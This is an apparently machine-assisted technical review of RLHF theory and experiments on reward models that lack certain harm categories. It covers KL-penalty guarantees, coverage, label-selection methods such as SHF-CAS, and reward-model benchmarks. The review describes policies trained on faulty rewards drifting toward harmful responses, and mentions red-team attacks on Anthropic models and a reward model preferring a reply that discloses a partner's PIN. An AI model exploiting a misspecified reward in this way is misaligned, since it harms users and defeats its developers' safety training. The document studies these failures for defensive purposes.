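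Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model whose scores a developer could clip, and it limits departures from the base policy only through the responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, the third of which the base policy never gives. A DPO policy can slightly underestimate the rewards of the first two and give the remaining probability to the third. With an error of 0.1 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, of the probability. The implied rewards are accurate to within 0.1 on all the data, yet the KL divergence from the base policy is infinite. Song and colleagues prove that such methods need global coverage.

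Partial coverage can be nearly as demanding as global coverage when β is small or the scores vary widely. If scores in the toxic-waste example can range from −3 to 3 and β = 1, the limit on the KL divergence is 6. Always giving the harmful response has a divergence of only 3.9, so the limit rules out no policy, and C is still 50. Song and colleagues warn that the ratio of probabilities can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. They conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to protect the policy as true pessimism would.

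The assumption about prompts matters more for missing categories. A KL penalty limits how much the policy's responses change, but it doesn't affect which prompts a developer uses. If annotators skipped toxic-waste questions and the reinforcement learning stage includes those questions, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines data coverage in a way that can handle new prompts. The definition takes two reward functions that the reward model could represent and divides their squared difference on one prompt and response by their average squared difference on the data. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest such ratio over all pairs of functions, prompts and responses. If D is small, any two of these functions that nearly agree on the data must nearly agree everywhere,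 so the reward model can generalise to a category missing from its training data.

The three-feature reward model described earlier doesn't meet this condition, because no response in its training data helps anyone do harm. Two versions that differ only in the weight on harm give the same scores on all the data but different scores in the toxic waste case, so D is infinite.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, when coverage is good, the KL penalty reduces how fast the number of samples needed to get within a small distance ε of the best policy grows, from 1/ε² to 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, these rates differ by a factor of 100. Their method collects feedback in two stages and needs a number of samples proportional to the larger of D²/β² and 1/(βε), apart from a factor for the complexity of the reward model, but it has no guarantee when D is infinite.

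### A rare category with weak labels

A category can also be present in the data but rare and poorly labelled. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) models this with a set of hard prompts that make up a fraction α of all prompts. The model has two possible worlds, and the best response differs between them only on the hard prompts. An algorithm receives n random prompts, can request a comparison on each, and must then produce a policy without knowing which world is real. The probability that a label favours a given response differs from one half by ε on hard prompts and is exactly one half on other prompts.

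Let G be the reward lost by using one world's best policy in the other. Gaikwad proves that for any algorithm, the expected shortfall in at least one of the worlds is at least

(G/4) × exp(−n α κ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε), or about 8ε² for small ε.

In the proof, κ measures how much a label on a hard prompt helps distinguish the worlds. About nα of the prompts are hard, so the total evidence is at most nακ. A standard inequality then gives a lower bound on the probability of choosing the wrong world.

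The bound shrinks to zero as n grows, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.17G after 100 prompts and 0.004G after 1,000.

Gaikwad proposes to overcome the limit with an oracle that flags hard prompts. The algorithm draws prompts until it has enough flagged ones, requests labels only on those, and follows the majority. To reduce the shortfall to η, it needs on average

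(1 / (2αε²)) × log(G/η)

prompts. For η = 0.01G and the same α and ε, this comes to about 4,600 prompts, of which about 230 need labels. The lower bound implies that any algorithm needs at least 790 prompts for that accuracy. Both numbers scale as 1/(αε²) when ε is small. The oracle can save a great deal of labelling, but the number of prompts still depends on α and ε in the same way.

The paper's definition of its labels also has a problem. It describes them as systematically biased, favouring the better response with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Suppose A is better in the first world and B in the second. In the first world, people choose A with probability ½ + ε. In the second, they choose B with probability ½ − ε, so they also choose A with probability ½ + ε. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so nobody could use them to tell the worlds apart,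 however many they collected and with or without the oracle.

The proofs work only if people choose A with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. The labels then favour the better response in both worlds, so the theorem is about a rare category whose labels are noisy but right more often than not, a problem that more data can fix. Biased labels would justify the subtitle, but flagging the hard prompts wouldn't help with them.

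The argument matters most for categories that annotation guidelines exclude. If annotators skip every hard prompt, the labels contain no evidence about which world is real. The exponent is then zero, and the minimum shortfall stays at G/4 however large the dataset is.

### Which responses to label

A developer with a limited labelling budget has to decide where to spend it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a procedure with three steps. Experts label n responses drawn from some distribution ρ, the developer uses the labels to correct an existing reward model or automated judge, and the policy then trains on the corrected reward. They prove that

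regret ≤ (1 / (2β)) × coverage factor × remaining error.

Regret here includes the KL penalty as well as the reward. The remaining error is the variance, over responses drawn from ρ, of the difference between the true and corrected rewards. A constant error has no variance, so it does not count. If we gradually change the corrected reward into the true one and train a policy at each point, the coverage factor is the largest ratio between the probability of a response under any of these policies and its probability under ρ.

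The proof starts from the fact that regret is exactly β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the ideal one. A Taylor expansion along the path between the two rewards expresses this divergence as a weighted average of the error's variance under the policies on the path. Each of those variances is at most the coverage factor times the error's variance under ρ, which gives the bound.

In the toxic-waste example, suppose the safe response is truly 3 points better, but the reward model scores the harmful one 3 points higher. Let β = 1 and let ρ be the base policy. Before any correction, the variance of the error is 0.02 × 0.98 × 6² ≈ 0.71, which is small because the harmful response is rare. Training raises that response's probability from 2% to 29%, so the coverage factor is 14.5. The bound on regret is 5.1, and the actual regret is 1.4.

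Dandapanthula and colleagues then look for the ρ with the smallest coverage factor. The true reward is unknown, so they assume that it and the corrected reward both lie within a set distance of the original reward. For each response, they find the highest probability it could have under a policy trained on any such reward, and they choose responses to label with probability proportional to these maxima. They prove that this distribution, the envelope, has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. The envelope can be computed from the policy trained on the original reward, by giving more weight to responses this policy rarely produces. They acknowledge that a developer typically can't verify the assumption about distance.

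#### A hundred rare bad responses

An example with one good response and K bad ones illustrates the benefit. The true reward is 0 for the good response and −1 for each bad one, but the uncorrected reward model scores every bad response above the good one by a margin m. The base policy gives a bad response with total probability p, spread evenly across the K bad responses. Each label corrects the score of only one response.

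Take K = 100, p = 0.01 and an allowed failure probability δ of 0.1. Each bad response then has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. The theorem shows that labels on the base policy's own responses fail if their number is at most

(K / 2p) × log(K / (8 log(1/δ))) = 5,000 × 1.692 ≈ 8,458.

Failure here means that, with probability at least 90%, ten or more bad responses still have the wrong score. Labels drawn from the envelope correct all 100, with the same probability, once their number reaches

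2(K + 1) × log(K/δ) = 202 × 6.908 ≈ 1,396.

The proof is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. Under the envelope, each bad response has a probability of at least 1 in 202. By the same reasoning, about 69,000 labels from the base policy would be enough to find every bad response. No sampling rule can reliably find them all with 84 or fewer labels.

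The result for the envelope requires strong enough optimisation. In terms of the KL weight, the condition is

β ≤ m / log((1 − p)/p) and β ≤ s / log(2K),

where s depends on the assumed distance between the true and uncorrected rewards. The first part means that training on the uncorrected reward would give bad responses at least half of the probability. For a margin of 3, it requires β to be at most 0.65. The second part requires s to be at least 5.3β. The result that base-policy labels fail doesn't need this condition, but with a large β the remaining errors do little damage.

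With a margin of 3 and β = 0.5, the policy would end up as follows:

- with no labels, 80% bad responses
- with 8,458 labels on the base policy's responses, about 64%, since on average 43 of the bad responses would still have the wrong score
- with all scores corrected, 0.14%

The base policy gives 1%, so even with thousands of expert labels in the wrong place, the trained policy would still be far worse.

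Most of the advantage comes from labelling what a policy trained on the faulty reward would produce. Drawing responses directly from that policy works just as well in this model, and the same proof gives 1,382 as a sufficient number. The envelope's extra reweighting matters in other cases, such as when the reward model underrates good responses that the base policy often gives. Training then drives the policy away from those responses, so its outputs no longer reveal the error.

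In practice, fewer labels might be enough than the model requires, because a label on one piece of advice about dumping chemicals would probably also correct the scores of similar advice. But all the rare responses in the model are bad, while a real policy also has a vast number of harmless ones. The envelope would use labels on those too, which would raise the number needed.

### Small reward changes and sudden policy changes

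Even small errors in an uncovered category can matter. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when there is no penalty and two responses have equal or nearly equal rewards, a tiny change in reward can move the optimal policy entirely from one response to the other. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness removes these jumps.

A KL penalty has the same smoothing effect, but its strength depends on β. Suppose a safe and a harmful response have equal scores and equal base probabilities, and an error raises the harmful response's score by 0.01. The harmful response's share then rises from 50% to 52.5% if β = 0.1, but to more than 99.99% if β = 0.001. The policy cliff is therefore mainly a concern for training with little or no KL penalty.

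A jump between two responses loses little reward if they really are almost equally good, since a small change in the reward function changes the best achievable reward only slightly. The jump is dangerous if the reward model scores them equally because it doesn't capture what makes them different, which could happen if it has no evidence about harm.

### From worst cases to trained networks

The negative results show that failure is possible but don't measure how often it happens. The four-response example depends on a particular choice of features, and even there the estimator is right about 73% of the time. The positive results cover every problem that meets their assumptions, but an engineer usually can't check those assumptions or calculate constants such as C and D for a large model.

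The biggest simplification is that Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed and learn only the weights, whereas training a reward model usually changes the whole network. They extend the error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave removing it as an open problem. The actual error could still be small, because the bound is only an upper limit.

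The features also determine whether what a reward model learned about violence carries over to a missing category such as toxic waste. The theorems take the features as given, so researchers have to test this by withholding a category from a real reward model's training data and checking how the model scores responses in that category.

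## The experiment with separate harm categories for policy and reward model

In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained a base policy on some kinds of harm and a reward model on mostly different ones, then ran reinforcement learning on prompts of every kind. They also proposed a way to choose which cases people should label to correct the reward model. They posted the paper in December 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

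### Nineteen categories, divided between two models

The harm categories come from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset built at Peking University. It has about 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs. Language models wrote 78% of the prompts, and small models based on Llama wrote the answers. A team of 28 annotators, helped by AI, marked each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe pairs to 19 categories, such as cybercrime, drugs, privacy violation and animal abuse. They also compared answers to the same prompt, judging harmlessness separately from helpfulness.

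Liu and colleagues used about 73,900 comparisons from this dataset for training and 8,200 for testing. Both models belong to Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023 that are small by current standards. The base policy is a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 7 of the categories. The reward model has 1 billion parameters and learned from comparisons in 8 categories, one of which the base policy had also learned. That divides the 19 categories as follows:

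| Which model learned the category | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Base policy only | 6 |
| Reward model only | 7 |
| Neither | 5 |

Eleven of the 19 categories were therefore uncovered for the reward model.

The categories overlap, however. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, and 0.36 between those for privacy violation and cybercrime. Their severity guide lists unauthorised dumping of toxic waste under public health, and mishandled industrial wastewater under environmental damage. A reward model trained on only one category in such a pair could still have learned something about the other, so the split is probably a milder test than the eleven missing categories suggest.

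A parallel experiment on helpfulness used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. The base policy learned from 30% of the training data and the reward model from another 30%, with a 10% overlap in prompts. The data was not split by kind of request, so this experiment tests what happens when a reward model has fewer examples, rather than none of a certain kind.

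### Complementary knowledge and shared ignorance

Liu and colleagues view fine-tuning as combining the knowledge of two models, the policy and the reward model. In the best case, the models have complementary knowledge. For example, a reward model that has learned about drugs can train the policy to handle drug questions, while the policy keeps its good behaviour on cybercrime. In the case of shared ignorance, neither model has learned enough about a category to judge a response.

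To find trouble, they look for proxy-policy conflicts, where the reward model and the base policy strongly disagree about a response. A conflict can go in either direction, and the response may be safe or harmful, so there are four types:

- The reward model favours a harmful response that the base policy rarely gives.
- The reward model penalises a safe response that the base policy often gives.
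- The reward model penalises a harmful response that the base policy often gives.
- The reward model favours a safe response that the base policy rarely gives.

Following the reward makes the policy worse in the top two cases and better in the bottom two. It would do harm in both of the paper's examples described earlier, the overrated answer about hiding chemical waste and the underrated answer about informed consent. But a conflict alone doesn't show which model is right, and the base policy would learn little from a reward model that always agreed with it.

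Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts often indicate shared ignorance. A simple calculation suggests that complementary knowledge could produce more of them. Suppose each model prefers the better of two responses 90% of the time in a category it has learned and 50% of the time in any other, and that their errors are independent. They would disagree in 18% of cases if both have learned the category, and in 50% if only one or neither has.

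If all 19 categories were the same size, the 13 that only one model had learned would produce 71% of the conflicts, and the five that neither had learned would produce 27%. Conflicts would still be worth labelling, because the reward model is often wrong in them, but they wouldn't specifically indicate that neither model had learned the category.

By the same calculation, a search for conflicts would miss the cases where both models are wrong, which would be a quarter of all cases in a category that neither has learned. The models would agree half the time, and half of those agreements would be on the worse response.

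### Two measures of conflict

The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score, or PACS, measures the conflict over a single response. It compares the response's proxy reward with its log-probability under the base policy. The two quantities have very different scales, so the comparison needs a common one. If z_r is the standardised reward and z_π the standardised log-probability, meaning that each has had its mean subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation, then the size of the conflict is

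PACS(x, y) = |z_r(x, y) − z_π(x, y)|.

The second measure, which the paper calls the Kendall-Tau (K-T) distance, covers all the responses to a prompt. It ranks N responses once by reward and once by probability under the base policy. A pair of responses is concordant if both rankings put them in the same order and discordant if the orders differ. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

K-T(x) = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2).

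Here is an invented example with four responses to the question about dumping toxic waste. The standardised values use the mean and standard deviation of these four responses.

| Response | Log-probability | Reward | z_π | z_r | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −20 | 1 | 1.34 | −0.45 | 1.79 |
| Careful answer | −30 | 0 | 0.45 | −1.34 | 1.79 |
| Vague answer | −40 | 2 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
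| Harmful instructions | −50 | 3 | −1.34 | 1.34 | 2.68 |

The harmful instructions have the highest PACS because the reward model ranks them first and the base policy ranks them last. The mean PACS is 1.79. Only one of the six pairs, the refusal and the careful answer, is in the same order in both rankings, so K-T is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67.

K-T is a correlation, although it is named a distance. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. A true Kendall tau distance counts discordant pairs, so it is 0 for identical rankings.

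Both measures also depend on response length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A refusal of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a log-probability of −13.9. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a log-probability of −22.3. The longer answer is less probable under the base policy even though each of its tokens is more probable. A reward model that gives higher scores to detailed answers would therefore conflict with the base policy over long answers in general, including harmless ones. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens would remove much of this effect.

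The theoretical argument for comparing reward with probability is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues write the optimal policy as proportional to exp(r), which would make log-probability increase with reward. But the exact solution also contains the base policy and β, so the reward determines how much a response's probability should change from its starting value. Even a perfect reward model's scores would conflict with the probabilities from a base policy that needed a lot of correction. PACS is better understood as a rough guide to where training will push strongly against the policy's existing tendencies than as a measure of error.

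### Selecting cases for people to label

The proposed method is called Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling, or SHF-CAS. One round works like this:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy for every prompt in the training set.
2. Calculate K-T for each prompt and drop the prompt unless K-T is below a chosen threshold.
3. Calculate PACS for each response to the remaining prompts. Keep a prompt, with all its responses, if their mean PACS is above a threshold δ.
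4. If this leaves more cases than the labelling budget allows, keep those with the highest mean PACS.
5. Ask people to judge the selected responses, and fine-tune the reward model on their judgements.
6. Train the policy on the full set of prompts with the corrected reward model.

Further rounds start from the new policy and reward model, until the budget runs out or no conflicts remain.

Because the method selects whole prompts, it can miss a single badly scored response. Suppose the base policy produces eight responses, seven safe and one harmful, and assigns the harmful one the lowest probability. The reward model ranks the seven safe responses in the same order as the base policy but gives the harmful one the highest score. Of the 28 pairs, 21 are concordant, so K-T is 0.5, which suggests fairly good agreement. If the rewards and log-probabilities are evenly spaced, the mean PACS is 0.76.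 Liu and colleagues used values of δ between 1 and 1.6, so their method would skip this prompt, although reinforcement learning would push the policy towards the harmful response. Selecting prompts by the highest PACS among their responses would include this prompt.

The example also assumes that the harmful response is sampled. The responses come from the base policy, so rare ones often don't appear. If 2% of responses are harmful, eight draws contain no harmful response for 85% of prompts.

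### What the experiment found

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues ran one round with eight responses per prompt and no budget limit. A larger reward model supplied the new labels in some runs and OpenAI's GPT-4o did in others, with no people taking part. The baselines were ordinary PPO with the original reward model and RSO, an earlier method that draws several responses and filters them using the proxy reward. A third baseline relabelled as many cases as SHF-CAS selected, but chose them at random.

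For safety, the gold reward came from a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, designed such models so that scores above zero mean unsafe and scores below zero mean safe. In an example from PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the cost model used here gives a polite reply to "hello" a score of −7.7. The gold reward for helpfulness came from a different model, for which higher scores are better.

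The table shows the average gold scores on the test sets. "Low", "middle" and "high" are the values of δ, which were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 for safety and 1, 1.2 and 1.5 for helpfulness.

| Method | Safety, model labels (lower is safer) | Safety, GPT-4o labels | Helpfulness, model labels (higher is better) | Helpfulness, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, no new labels | 3.92 | – | −2.32 | – |
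| RSO | 2.84 | – | −1.02 | – |
| Random, low | 2.27 | 2.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Random, middle | 2.29 | 1.89 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Random, high | −0.64 | −1.46 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| SHF-CAS, low | 1.59 | 1.31 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| SHF-CAS, middle | 1.60 | 1.21 | 2.31 | 2.18 |
| SHF-CAS, high | −2.90 | −3.53 | 3.36 | 3.31 |

With the original reward model, the policy's responses scored above zero on average, which is the unsafe side. With the reward model corrected by SHF-CAS, the average fell well below zero at the highest threshold but stayed above zero at the two lower ones. Even when the average is below zero, some responses can still be clearly harmful if enough others score very low.

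The safety judge also has weaknesses. Dai and colleagues report that their unified cost model correctly ranked pairs of responses 70% of the time and correctly classified 86% of responses as safe or unsafe. They labelled its training data using 14 harm categories. Liu and colleagues say the judge was trained on the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, but this was probably an earlier version of the dataset. The judge dates from about spring 2024, according to the file history of PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-unified-cost*, and Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) first presented the 19 categories in June of that year. The judge's training data may therefore include few examples from some of the categories that the experiment is about.

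The judge also supplied the safety labels in the "model labels" column, so the same model corrected the reward for those policies and later graded them. This could have inflated their scores, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because the policies whose labels came from GPT-4o scored even better with the judge at every threshold.

### Whether ordinary PPO made the policy worse

The results table has no row for the base policy, so it is unclear whether ordinary PPO, which scored 3.92, made the policy more or less safe. PPO made it much less safe if the base policy scored 0, but safer if it scored 6. It is also unclear whether PPO made the policy more or less helpful.

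Liu and colleagues describe the base policy as already strong on general safety, but there are reasons to measure this. The policy had learned only 7 of the 19 categories. Roughly half of the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe, and the safer of two answers can still be harmful, so imitating the preferred answers wouldn't guarantee safe behaviour. Models without safety training can also start out quite unsafe. Dai and colleagues found that Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, gave harmful responses to 53% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of reinforcement learning with newly collected safety labels, this fell to 2.45%.

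The experiment does show that errors in the original reward model limited the policy's safety, since the same base policy became much safer with a corrected reward model than with the original one. This shortfall is close to regret as defined in the theorems.

It is less clear how much of the shortfall came from missing categories. The scores are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show whether the policy did worst in the 11 uncovered categories. Besides widening coverage, the new labels were for responses from the Pythia policy itself, whereas the original comparisons were between answers written by Llama-based models. Training on that policy's style of writing might improve a reward model even if every new label came from a category already covered. The reward model also had only 1 billion parameters, so it may have made errors in covered categories as well.

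Separate scores for the four groups of categories, before and after PPO, would settle much of this. If missing categories were the main cause, PPO should do relatively well in the eight categories the reward model had learned and badly in the other 11. Even then, some of the damage could be spillover, because PPO trained on prompts from the whole dataset. A reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, spread over all 19 categories, would show how much coverage matters.

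### How much of the gain comes from targeting

SHF-CAS beat random selection in all 12 comparisons in the table, across both tasks and both sources of labels. This is good evidence that choosing high-conflict cases helps, although the table gives only one average per setting and doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs.

Random selection nevertheless achieved most of targeted selection's improvement over ordinary PPO. On safety, with model labels and the highest threshold, random labels lowered the score by 4.56 points and targeted labels by 6.82, so random labels provided 67% of the gain. On helpfulness, the gains were 3.35 points with random labels and 5.68 with targeted labels, or 59%. A developer whose reward model lacks certain categories would get much of the benefit from labelling randomly chosen responses from the policy across the full range of prompts.

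Raising the threshold δ shrank both the SHF-CAS and random sets, yet scores improved for both at high thresholds. Between the middle and high thresholds, the safety score with model labels, where lower is better, fell by 4.50 points for SHF-CAS and by 2.93 points for random selection. Liu and colleagues interpret the better scores at high thresholds as a sign that the most extreme conflicts are the most valuable to label. That doesn't explain the 2.93-point fall, because the randomly selected cases did not become more extreme.

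One possible explanation is chance. Another is that fine-tuning on a very large set of new labels harmed the reward model, for instance by overwriting what it had learned from the original comparisons. A third is that policies trained on fewer cases stayed closer to where they started. Liu and colleagues write that, for the random baseline, the base policy was fine-tuned with PPO on the randomly sampled cases, so a smaller set may also have meant less reinforcement learning. If so, better scores after less training would suggest that the base policy was safer than the trained ones. The missing row could have confirmed this.

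The gap between random and targeted selection is a better measure of the benefit of targeting than the scores themselves. On safety with model labels, the gap was 0.68 points at the low threshold, 0.69 at the middle one and 2.26 at the high one. On helpfulness, it was 2.11, 1.80 and 2.33. Extreme conflicts seem especially valuable for safety, but only at the highest threshold tested. For helpfulness, the threshold made little difference to the gap.

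### Where the text and the table disagree

In both tasks, nearly all the improvement came between the middle and high thresholds, although Liu and colleagues write that raising δ "consistently improves overall alignment performance". Between the low and middle thresholds, the safety score with model labels worsened slightly, from 1.59 to 1.60. Helpfulness fell from 2.33 to 2.31 with model labels and from 2.35 to 2.18 with GPT-4o's, so a developer couldn't assume that raising the threshold somewhat would improve the policy.

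The paper also reports how well each trained policy agrees with the gold reward, using PACS and K-T. Liu and colleagues write that K-T on the safety task decreases slightly as δ rises, which they explain by saying that a safer model's remaining conflicts are subtler. But their table shows no such decrease. K-T for SHF-CAS rises from 0.0019 to 0.34 with model labels and from 0.0007 to 0.11 with GPT-4o's, and since K-T is a correlation, this means better agreement. PACS also rises, from 0.0003 to 0.16, but this indicates worse agreement.

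The two values at the low threshold seem to conflict. A PACS of 0.0003 suggests almost perfect agreement between the policy and the judge, while a K-T of 0.0019 suggests no relation between their rankings. A policy that gave nearly the same response every time could produce both numbers. Identical responses leave almost nothing to disagree about, and tied pairs are neither concordant nor discordant, which brings K-T close to zero. If that happened, a low PACS after training would indicate lost variety rather than good alignment. Measuring how much the eight responses to each prompt differed would show whether it did.

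On helpfulness, PACS fell steadily, but K-T dipped at the middle threshold with both kinds of labels before rising, although the text describes a steady improvement in both measures. The claim that random selection did worse than SHF-CAS on every measure holds throughout the table.

### When agreement is safe

SHF-CAS sends people only the conflicts between the reward model and the base policy, so it relies on the two being right when they agree. That is reasonable if the base policy is usually right and the two models make independent errors. Suppose the base policy prefers the worse of two responses in 10% of cases and the reward model does so in 30%. If the errors are independent, the models agree in 66% of cases, and about 4.5% of those agreements are wrong.

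Now suppose the reward model is also wrong every time the base policy is wrong. The models agree in 80% of cases, and 12.5% of those agreements are wrong. People would see only the cases in which the base policy was right and the reward model was wrong, so they would miss all of the base policy's errors, because the models agree on them.

The policy and reward model could plausibly share errors in this experiment, because both come from the Pythia family, whose members learned from the same text, and both then learned from the same dataset of safety judgements. Such a shared starting point is common in practice, since developers often build a reward model from an earlier version of the policy. A high probability under the base policy may also reflect how common a kind of response was in its training text more than how good the response is.

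Reinforcement learning can make an agreed error worse. If the reward model agreed perfectly with the base policy, its reward would be a constant plus c × log π_base(y|x) for some positive c. Substituting this into the exact solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + c/β).

Training then strengthens whatever preference the base policy already has. With c = β = 1, a policy that gives a harmful response 2% of the time ends up at 0.04%. A policy that starts at 60% rises to 69%, or to 99% with β = 0.1. In both cases PACS is 0 and K-T is 1, so SHF-CAS would send neither case to a person. A base policy is most likely to start with the wrong preference in the five categories that neither model had learned.

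## How reward models score kinds of text they were not trained on

Researchers can test how a reward model scores text from a category missing from its training data without having to train a policy. Anthropic published an early test of this kind in 2022, using helpfulness and harmlessness as the two categories.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons. For one, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues then trained reward models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons from the two sets. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness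 to all harmlessness in steps of 10%.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance (50%) on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. They tended to prefer the wrong reply, probably because a refusal is usually the less helpful reply to an ordinary request but the less harmful reply to a dangerous one.

Adding a small amount of the missing kind of data seems to fix most of this problem, at least in large models. Their average accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness rose steeply once the training data included some of both, then levelled off. The smallest addition tested was only 4,200 comparisons. Imbalance also reduced accuracy less in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

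The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness matters as much as the gap in the data, because a missing category is most dangerous when people want the opposite of what they want in other categories. Bai and colleagues also mixed their conversations with comparisons of summaries, where good work doesn't conflict with being helpful or harmless. Large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

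Another pair of reward models shows the same reversal in a single feature. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) compared two small models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both had learned from comparisons of researched answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and one had also learned from HH-RLHF, including its harmlessness comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the HH-RLHF texts for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to or subtracted from a model's score.

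The reward model trained without safety data scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, with the prompt and other features held constant, while the model trained with safety data scored it 2.09 points higher. Unlike the invented three-feature reward model discussed earlier, whose weight on harm was near zero, the real model without safety data had a weight with the wrong sign. It still agreed with people on 57% of all HH-RLHF pairs, many of which are about helpfulness, so its overall accuracy did little to reveal the problem.

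### Differences between categories

Public benchmarks cover more categories and many more reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six categories, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five categories, each prompt comes with one good response and three worse ones. A reward model succeeds if it scores the good response highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

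*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow different users' preferences. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses to the same task in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four, and two paraphrases of that prompt. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and judges, where a judge is a language model prompted to rate or rank responses.

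The table shows results for the leading reward model on RewardBench 2 and the best one on RMGAP that outputs a score directly.

| Test | Best category | Worst category | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, one of four | staying on topic, 98.4% | precise instructions, 66.3% | 25% |
| RMGAP, one of four | chat, 56.1% | reasoning, 42.0% | 25% |
| RMGAP, pairs | safety, 73.2% | reasoning, 65.9% | 50% |

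The spread can be much wider in other models. One reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 96.9% on RewardBench 2's safety questions but 37.5% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database entry covering 188 tested models, lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning it remains difficult overall.

A low score may reflect the difficulty of the task more than gaps in the training data. In RMGAP's reasoning category, for example, Zhou and Li checked that the answers were correct and varied only their style. The 42% score therefore measures how well a reward model matches a style of explanation to a request, not whether it can spot a wrong proof. They suggest that the differences are harder to detect in mathematical answers because these leave less room for stylistic variation.

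Malik and colleagues provide better evidence about training data because they trained their own reward models on two public preference collections. The Skywork collection helped most with safety and staying on topic, while the Tulu collection helped most with factual accuracy. Combining them gave the best average score for every base model. In mathematics, however, the choice of collection showed no clear pattern. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that is strong at mathematics, beat some reward models ten times their size. What a model learned before reward training can therefore make up for a category missing from the preference data, or limit what it learns from them.

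That earlier knowledge can also be lost. *VERA* (2026) adapted judges based on Qwen3 using general judgements and preferences, with no training objective for safety. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 improved in the other five categories but fell on safety, from 81.4% to 50.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the 14-billion-parameter judge. Both stayed above the chance level of 25%, unlike the reward models of Bai and colleagues, but a developer who measured only the adapted skills would have missed the decline in safety.

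### What a safety score measures

Benchmarks use "safety" for different tests. In RewardBench 2, each safety question has one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score. In RMGAP, the safety prompts only sound dangerous, and Zhou and Li removed standard refusals from the responses. A reward model could do well on either test without being able to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. To show that it can, it would have to do well on both kinds of prompt, with refusals among the responses to each.

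A category called "safety" also combines many types of harm. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) looked at three of them in 24,017 conversations in which crowdworkers had attacked Anthropic's models. Only 1,713 conversations, or 7%, concerned information hazards, such as revealing private data. Among successful attacks, Anthropic's harmlessness reward model rated information hazards as less harmful than malicious uses or hateful content.

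The reward model may score these replies too leniently because it was trained on few examples of them. But the crowdworkers may also have considered the replies less harmful, and they may have been right. The scores are for different prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable. To show an error, researchers would need reliable comparisons between two replies to the same question about private data.

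### Dialects and languages

Changing the language gives researchers a cleaner test, because they can translate a comparison and keep its correct answer. For *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues used rules to rewrite 1,843 RewardBench comparisons in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sounds. They tested 17 reward models, including some policies trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, where chance is 50%. Every model did worse, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount, and the largest drop was 7 percentage points.

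A few of these errors concerned safety. One model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave a partner's iPhone PIN when the prompt was in standard English, but it reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

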